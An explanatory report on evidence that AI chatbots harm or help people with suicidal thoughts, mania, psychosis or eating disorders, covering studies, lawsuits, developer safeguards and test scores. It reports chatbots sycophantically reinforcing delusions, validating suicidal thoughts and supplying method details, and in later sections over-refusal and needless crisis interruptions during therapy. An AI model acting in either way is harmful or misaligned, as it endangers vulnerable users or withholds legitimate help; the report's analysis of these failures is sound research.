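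The 38 cases among 53,974 patients (0.07%) do not establish the rate of harm, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed notes that mentioned only Gemini or Claude. Nobody knows how many of the patients used a chatbot. In Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", but he also acknowledges that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase in such notes over time.

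Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 28 (0.013%) with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and chatbot use that appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Seven of the 28 had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

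Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a higher proportion than among patients whose records mentioned AI in other ways. People may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot's influence early in an illness. But clinicians may also ask more about what preceded a first episode and record more of the answers.

Bergson and colleagues note that their estimate is close to OpenAI's figure of 0.01% for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means little, because their estimate is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of messages.

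### What teenagers report

In a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Nagata and colleagues, summarising the survey, report that 47.1% had experienced at least one chatbot-related harm. Thirteen-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to report several kinds of harm, including encouragement of self-harm, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. The senior author, Sameer Hinduja, concluded that conversational AI is "not yet consistently safe for young people".

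These percentages are far higher than the figures from health records, partly because every participant was asked about harm. The survey could also include teenagers who had never seen a clinician. But it relied on the teenagers' own interpretation of what a chatbot had written. Some might count a story about self-harm as encouragement, while others might miss real encouragement because it sounded kind.

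False answers, given as a joke or because someone misread the question, can inflate a survey figure. False positives inflate counts of rare conversations in the same way. If 5% of teenagers had had an experience and said so, and 10% of the others falsely said they had, the survey figure would be 14.5%. Nobody has measured the error rate for these questions.

The survey is better evidence that many teenagers remember disturbing replies than that 14.7% received them. It does not establish whether the respondents then harmed themselves. Researchers would need the teenagers' chat logs to check what the chatbots wrote, and a record of what happened afterwards to check for self-harm.

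### Evidence of benefit

Some people credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. About 3% reported, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

The students' reports are the same kind of evidence as a teenager's report of harm and have the same weakness, because the students could not know what would have happened without Replika. The researchers also surveyed people who were still using the app. Anyone it had upset would have been more likely to leave, and anyone who had died could not take part.

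AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 19.2% of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Of those who had, 91.7% considered the advice helpful. AJMC adds that this may be partly because chatbots tend to affirm users. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated affirming responses highly.

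Randomised trials provide stronger evidence because they include a comparison group. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list, which is evidence that Therabot helped them. But specialists designed Therabot and staff monitored its conversations, so the result does not apply directly to ChatGPT. Average improvement in a small trial is also little evidence about rare, severe harms.

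A chatbot could comfort thousands of lonely users and still give one of them information that contributes to a death. The balance of benefit and harm across all users matters to a regulator, but a bereaved family asking whether one conversation contributed to a death can't learn that from the benefits to other people.

### Reverse causation and selection

People who use chatbots heavily for emotional support tend to have worse mental health, but their poor mental health may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it (reverse causation). Someone who is depressed may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, and someone who is manic may message one all night because they already can't sleep.

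Nagata and colleagues cite a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. The adolescents' wish for escape and social connection accounted for much of the link. This is evidence that depression and anxiety lead to AI dependence rather than result from it, but the study did not examine mania or the effects of particular harmful replies. Serious harm to a few adolescents could also be hidden in an average across many.

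Mental illness can lead people to use chatbots more, and chatbots could at the same time worsen the illness by reinforcing their beliefs. In a survey of 1,003 young adults, those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively. A single survey cannot show whether the risk led to heavier use, the use raised the risk, or both.

Published cases are not typical of users in crisis, because journalists and lawyers look for cases with a terrible outcome and a striking transcript. A review of 36 cases from news reports, summarised in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, found that severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. Chatbots may be more dangerous for adolescents, but news outlets are also more likely to report a teenager's death than an adult's.

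ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. Worldwide, about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If the rate were the same among a billion users, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide in a year, and many would have used ChatGPT shortly beforehand. A list of such deaths therefore cannot show that ChatGPT raised the risk. But with that many users, even a 1% increase in risk would cause about 900 extra deaths a year, and a 1% decrease would prevent as many. None of the studies described here could detect a change that small.

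Developers may be best placed to make a fair comparison. A company introducing a new safeguard could turn it on for randomly chosen groups of users at different times and compare the groups' outcomes. It would need information about outcomes outside the chat, with strict privacy protections, and it could not ethically delay a safeguard already known to work. No company appears to have published such a study.

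### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits can provide a detailed account of one person's conversations, which surveys and health records lack. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16.

The Raines allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and gradually began to confide in it. They claim that over several months it validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his parents, gave him information about methods and helped him plan his death. Courthouse News quotes their allegation that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it encouraged whatever he expressed. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from the family's lawyers, adds that ChatGPT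 gave him detailed instructions in the last hours of his life.

The parents also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. It adds an allegation that OpenAI weakened its safeguards for conversations about suicide in the year before Adam's death.

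OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused the death. It gave several grounds:

- Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.
- ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.
- He broke the terms of use, which required parental permission for users under 18 and prohibited both using ChatGPT for self-harm and getting round its safeguards.
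- The family's complaint quoted the chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make the third claim, that he would have lived without ChatGPT's replies, harder to prove. They do not refute it, because most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT often gave appropriate advice, but not that it withheld dangerous information. The terms of use concern who is legally at fault and have little bearing on what influenced Adam. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had not explained what ChatGPT wrote in Adam's final hours.

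No court has yet decided which account is correct. In February 2026, a judge placed the case in a coordinated proceeding with other suits against OpenAI, although the Raines objected. The case had not reached a verdict by early December.

### The Character.AI cases

The first major lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide concerned the companion platform Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She alleged that the product's design had drawn her son into harmful emotional dependence and that the company was liable for his death.

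The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI was a service whose output was protected speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that US District Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue in May 2025. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, emphasised that the founders and Google also remained in the case. For this ruling, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not determine what caused Garcia's son's death.

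Other families filed similar suits. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and cases from Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms. The settlements ended the cases before a jury could weigh the evidence on causation and did not establish whether the companies were at fault. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid legal costs and publicity.

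### The suits against OpenAI

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project filed them on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

The four who died were Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti. Lacey was 17, and his family allege that ChatGPT gave him information about a suicide method. The surviving plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in July 2025 that Irwin went to hospital with manic episodes after ChatGPT encouraged his theory about faster-than-light travel.

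In a 2026 lawsuit, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged manic thinking and behaviour, leading to his suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). In another suit, filed in June, a family alleges that GPT-4o reinforced a 24-year-old woman's suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from seeking help (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide*). None of the suits described here centres on calorie restriction.

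Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and did not end the conversation when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) also reports an allegation that ChatGPT helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. If the transcript supports these claims, serious failures continued after the improvements OpenAI announced in October 2025.

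In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count five private complaints that week, including a proposed class action, as well as separate suits by eight states.

#### The coordinated proceeding

California lets one judge manage related cases from different counties to avoid repeated searches for evidence and conflicting rulings. The cases remain separate, and each family still has to prove its own claims. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, brought together 12 suits, including *Raine* and the seven from November. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it.

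Press reports do not always agree on the number of cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13, but the court's order names 12 and leaves out another because the judge had no proof of proper notice. According to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), there were about two dozen by July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Focal News, a local outlet, put the total at 33 on 1 December, which fits the trend but does not come from the court. The cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman.

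Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide. A state case concerns her death, and a federal case concerns his. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Both cases rely on Soelberg's use of ChatGPT, but the causal question is separate for each death, so a court could find that the chatbot contributed to one and not the other.

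### How courts treat causation in suicide

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of responsibility between an earlier wrong and the death, but there are exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to suicide. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

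A hospital or jail may also be liable because it has a duty to protect people in its care. California's Supreme Court declined to extend that duty to church counsellors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a case brought by the parents of a 24-year-old man who had died by suicide. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has even less responsibility than a pastor. But the parents in *Nally* mainly complained that the counsellors had failed to refer their son to a psychiatrist, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death.

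*OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use* explains that *Raine* also centers on whether the alleged failures were a "substantial factor" in the harm. In California, a substantial factor is one that contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It need not be the only cause, but it usually does not count if the same harm would have happened without it, so the third claim is part of the legal test.

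In a civil case, the family has to show that causation is more likely than not. Statistical evidence alone may fall short of this even when a danger is real. Suppose that a certain kind of reply raised the risk of suicide among similar users from 1% to 1.5%. Of every 15 deaths among users who received it, ten would have happened anyway and five would be due to the reply. The probability that the reply caused any given death would then be:

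(1.5 − 1) / 1.5 ≈ 33%

On these invented numbers, the reply would be causing many deaths, but no family could win on the statistics alone. The risk would have to double before the probability that the reply caused a particular death reached 50%. A jury would also see the transcript. If a person had been hesitating, received specific information and used it within the hour, the probability in that case could be much higher than the average. The available research does not give the actual risks, so transcripts and expert testimony are likely to be especially important.

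### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, a family must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. Strict liability traditionally covers physical goods, not services. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service.

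Judge Conway's ruling in the Character.AI case distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in its conversations, and allowed product claims about the design. This distinction is hard to apply to the three harmful responses because the danger is in the words. A family could describe sycophancy, memory or the lack of a cut-off as a design defect. The company could answer that the complaint is about what the chatbot wrote, which may be protected as speech.

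Older speech cases favour the companies. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. It held that the music was protected speech and that the death was not a foreseeable result. Harm is easier to foresee with a chatbot than with a song, however, because a chatbot responds to each user individually, and the user may already have written that they want to die.

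Families can also sue for negligence without having to show that a chatbot is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. That case concerned social media, so it did not settle whether a chatbot's reply can cause a suicide. No private suit over the chatbot responses described here appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, and Swift reports that the coordinated litigation could last for years.

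## Safeguards built by developers and what they achieve

Chatbot developers use several safeguards, starting with the model's training and ending, in rare cases, with an alert to the user's parents. They describe most of these safeguards in public documents but publish much less about how well each one works.

### Written policies and training

In October 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the written policy for how its models should behave, to state more explicitly that they should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, respond safely to possible signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. Anthropic has a protocol for suicide and self-harm, under which Claude should respond with empathy, refer users to trained people and encourage users to contact someone they trust. Even a policy that covers a condition can be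 too general to settle a real case, such as whether a model instructed to respond safely to mania should help a sleepless user write a resignation letter.

Developers use post-training to teach models to follow the policy. For the October 2025 update, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired replies, and more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies or gave advice. Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding appropriate answers, using people's preferences and examples based on the company's ideas about Claude's character, with help from in-house experts. Clinicians may object to a flattering reply that an ordinary rater would approve of, but they review only a small sample of the situations that will come up in use.

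Older refusal training taught a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which works badly when the danger depends on who is asking. OpenAI's safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), instead has graders score the reply for safety and helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to set the reward. A reply that supplies a suicide method gets almost no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal also gets little, because it helps little. A reply that leaves out the method and responds to the person's distress can score well on both.

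Models sometimes decline an explicit request but then supply closely related dangerous detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports this pattern in replies framed as harm reduction. Most of the model's shortfall came from questions about illegal drugs, and a smaller part came from disordered eating. Many of the replies discouraged the behaviour but still gave procedural detail, much like the replies in Pucci and colleagues' test that advised seeing a doctor and then supplied the meal plan.

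### Checking messages as they arrive

Stamatis and colleagues describe the risk classifier in Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash, which is unusually well documented. A fast program first flags any message that might concern suicide or self-injury, even though this produces many false alarms. A slower language model then checks each flag. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. The classifier works separately from the conversational model, so either can catch a risk that the other misses.

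A classifier can also identify a subject correctly but rate the content as less serious than it is. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content for this reason.

Most classifiers would also miss a danger that becomes clear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this with "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the rate of safe replies to difficult suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations improved by 39%. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so the absolute improvement could be large or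 small. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes.

Once a system detects risk, it can send the message to another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. He was responding to complaints from GPT-4o users, some of whom disliked having another model take over.

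Switching a conversation to a second model helps only if that model handles the user's condition better. On a test that OpenAI defines as covering signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, GPT-5's reasoning version scored 0.466 out of 1. The default model of August 2025 scored 0.251, and the default model that OpenAI had retrained by October scored 0.944. Specific training therefore improved the score much more than extra reasoning did.

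### Helplines, breaks and ended conversations

The helplines in Claude's crisis banner come from ThroughLine, a company with a helpline directory. Inflection AI's chatbot Pi also uses ThroughLine. Claude's banner also appears when somebody asks how to help a person in distress. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, and it will not return for about two hours.

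Common Sense Media credits Claude for its crisis resources but recommends that teenagers not use it for emotional support, because it cannot reliably judge when to give information, listen or refer them to help. Crisis banners are also easy to ignore, and no developer appears to have published how many users contact a helpline after seeing one, or whether those who do are safer.

Stopping the conversation is a stronger measure. According to Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, Pi interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm, and Gemini has a similar cut-off. By contrast, when Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end persistently abusive conversations in August 2025, it told the models not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. An interruption stops a model from giving more dangerous detail, but it also leaves the user on their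 own.

OpenAI also has a milder safeguard, a reminder to take a break during long sessions. It is one of the few product features that could help a manic user who has been typing all night, because it depends on session length rather than alarming messages. But the user can ignore it, and OpenAI has not reported whether people with signs of mania stop when they see it.

### Age, parents and emergency services

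Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In December 2025 it was also developing a classifier to detect less direct signs that a user is under 18.

OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them stricter protection. ChatGPT estimates users' ages from signals such as the times of day they are active, and adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model applies tighter limits to content about eating disorders, body image and self-harm when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. In tests of these limits, eating disorders were among the areas where the model improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the adult rules apply to a 19-year-old with anorexia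 and to a 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult.

ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT and turn off features such as memory. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parents. The alert brings in someone who knows the teenager and can act offline, but it requires a linked account and could make matters worse if the parent is part of the problem. For adults, OpenAI now lists connecting users with someone they trust as one of ChatGPT's responses to distress.

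Developers are more reluctant to call the emergency services. In August 2025, if a user planned to hurt others, OpenAI sent the conversation to human reviewers, who could contact the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. When it launched parental controls a month later, it was considering contacting the emergency services if a teenager was in immediate danger and it could not reach the parents. Anthropic's protocol calls for assessing how specific and imminent the danger is when someone else reports a concern about a user, but does not specify whether staff would then call for help.

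The table shows which conditions some of these safeguards cover, according to the developers' documents.

| Safeguard | Suicide and self-harm | Mania | Eating disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated tests before release | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic; OpenAI for under-18s |
| Risk classifier with crisis banner | Anthropic, Slingshot AI | None described | None described |
| Safety notes across conversations | OpenAI | None described | None described |
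| Stricter limits for teenagers | OpenAI | None described | OpenAI |

Most of the protection for mania and eating disorders is therefore in the model's training.

### OpenAI's October 2025 claims

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI claimed that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI had released the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It based the range on estimates from real traffic, and also reported automated test results and clinicians' ratings.

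| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired replies in real traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it falls short of the company's written guides in any way, whether it supplies something dangerous or only leaves out a referral. A 65% fall in undesired replies therefore does not mean a 65% fall in dangerous ones. OpenAI also did not publish the original rate in real traffic, so the 65% could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

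The automated tests each used more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies. On psychosis and mania, the scores imply that the share of undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. OpenAI scored the replies against the same guides it used to teach GPT-5, so part of the improvement may reflect how well the model learned those guides rather than how well the guides protect people.

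The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, though they compared the update with GPT-4o rather than August's GPT-5. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing if half the replies were desirable. Their ratings are the best evidence in the announcement that replies improved, but OpenAI chose both the clinicians and the conversations.

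The default version of GPT-5.1, released in November, lost some of this gain. OpenAI reported that the model scored 0.883 on the mental health test, down from 0.944 in October. Its score for requests for self-harm instructions rose slightly, from 0.943 to 0.950.

### System cards

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and known risks, with most major releases. In the cards for Claude, scores for single messages have long been high and have varied much less than those for whole conversations. The suicide and self-harm scores Anthropic published in December 2025 show the same difference.

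| Appropriate replies | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over an older conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

For the last row, Anthropic gave each model a real conversation that a user had shared as feedback, in which an older Claude had sometimes responded badly. The model being tested read the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to respond differently.

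A similar test for sycophancy is more relevant to mania, and the results were much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. It attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive. Anthropic had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which made the model more pleasant but may also have made it less likely to stop praising a manic user's plan.

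Later multi-turn scores are hard to compare. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary links the rise to updated graders, so the new scoring may explain part of it. Opus 4.6 also scored well below the older Opus 4.5, which may mean the test had become harder.

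In the card for its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse and said that new system instructions in the Claude app had largely fixed the problem. System instructions again improved multi-turn results with Fable 5.1, especially for suicide and self-harm.

Fable 5.1's overall single-turn score covers 16 kinds of harmful request, many of them unrelated to mental health. The model avoided helping with 94.67% of requests through the API and 99.53% in the Claude app, so the app's system instructions reduced failures from about one in 19 to one in 200. The card has separate tests for suicide and disordered eating, but none for mania. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a newer version followed on 9 November.

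For ChatGPT, the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 reports that the model did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety category on difficult examples from real traffic. Astra also improved in multi-turn conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. But in Rosebud's small outside test, Astra had more critical failures than Sol.

Google's model cards have been less informative. The November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro compared the model with its predecessor on broad measures such as text safety and tone. It gave no separate score for suicide, mania or eating disorders, so outside tests are a better source for Gemini.

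### Why outside tests give different scores

GPT-5.1 scored 0.950 on OpenAI's test of requests for self-harm instructions, which suggests that about one reply in 20 was unsafe. Yet Stamatis and colleagues judged as harmful 44% of the same model's replies to CCDH's prompts about suicide and self-harm. Both results could be accurate, because the tests used different prompts and definitions of harm. OpenAI draws its examples from real conversations and can train later models to handle similar ones, whereas CCDH wrote its prompts to expose failures.

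Two tests of GPT-5 that used the same prompts produced different rates of harmful replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) repeated its own test in *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025) and judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Stamatis and colleagues sent the CCDH prompts to GPT-5 and, using an LLM judge, found harmful content in 20% of replies, or 31% after the user claimed an innocent purpose. The model may have changed between the two tests, but differences in grading probably explain much of the gap.

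How much safer a new model appears also depends on which earlier model the developer compares it with. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2 gave fewer undesirable replies in sensitive conversations than earlier versions. On the CCDH suicide and self-harm prompts, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 but worse than the original GPT-5.

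Most outside testers use the API rather than a company's own app. Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the two differ for its August 2026 test. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave it anonymised information about how real users talk about mental health, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Such arrangements can make outside tests more representative, but they depend on the companies' cooperation.

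### 20,000 real conversations with Ash

Stamatis and colleagues also examined how safeguards performed with real users, which few developers have done publicly. They sampled 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's classifier had not.

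| Step | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge flagged possible risk | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had also detected it | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed the rest | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The December figures are lower partly because the researchers required the judge to flag a conversation in three of its four readings, rather than one as in September. The earlier rule had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reviewing.

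The classifier missed 80 conversations with a confirmed risk, and the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had invented a private code for thoughts of self-harm. The classifier missed the coded messages, but the model interpreted them correctly and offered help. These results are good evidence for having two separate safeguards.

The paper's headline failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations, but those 800 include hundreds of false alarms and all the cases the classifier caught. Of the 80 confirmed risks that the classifier missed, the model failed to give resources in 3 (3.75%). The classifier missed at least 15% of the real risks among flagged conversations, even if all 456 of its detections were correct.

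Psychologists also reviewed 600 random conversations to look for risks that the judge might have missed. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations, but most conversations involve no such risk. Among those that do, Ash could still fail in as many as 46%, because the sample included only six. The sample also suggests that about 200 of the 20,000 conversations contained a real risk, in which case the classifier missed around 40% of them. That estimate is very rough because it also relies on only six cases.

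The study checked only whether users received crisis resources, not whether the rest of the reply was safe or useful. In one of the three failures, Ash got the user to agree to contact another person but gave no helpline. In another, the user later reported that the conversation had reduced an urge to self-harm. The study did not cover mania or eating disorders, and the researchers caution that each would need its own checks.

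For the comparison with general-purpose models, the researchers used the CCDH prompts and tested every model without its product safeguards. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful, from results published in 2026. The last two columns cover prompts in which the user added an innocent reason for asking.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Suicide and self-harm, with a reason | Eating disorders, with a reason |
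|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% | 10.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 29.6% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 38.1% | 58.1% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% |

Every model, including Ash, did worse on eating disorders than on suicide and self-harm. Ash had the lowest rates overall, but its large lead over Gemini 3 Flash on suicide and self-harm disappeared when the user gave a reason.

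Slingshot AI employs most of the researchers and helped fund the work of another. It has an interest in showing that a specialised chatbot is safer than ChatGPT. The researchers report the failures openly, but the real conversations are private, so outsiders cannot check the psychologists' labels.

### The costs of caution

False alarms are the most visible drawback. In the random sample of Ash conversations, the LLM judge flagged 11, but only six contained a real risk. Anthropic accepts false alarms from its banner because it would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss somebody who could use it. That is sensible for a message the user can dismiss, but a false alarm that ends a conversation or alerts a parent does more harm.

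Safety instructions can also make a model refuse harmless requests more often. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 1.54% in the Claude app. For Fable 5.1, the rate rose from zero to 0.34%. These increases are small and come with far fewer harmful replies, but the percentages do not measure how a refusal affects someone who has just disclosed something painful.

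#### Whether safety training harms therapy

In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot habits that look safe can undermine treatment. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two downloadable models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. In this therapy, the patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and learns that the distress is survivable. A therapist who keeps interrupting with reassurance can prevent that learning.

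The models often interrupted. Three of them told the patient "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of replies. LLM judges flagged 274 cases in which a model gave a crisis line or emergency advice during an exercise that did not call for it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sometimes mistook a memory for a current emergency. It told a patient recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, so a test of empathy would have missed these problems.

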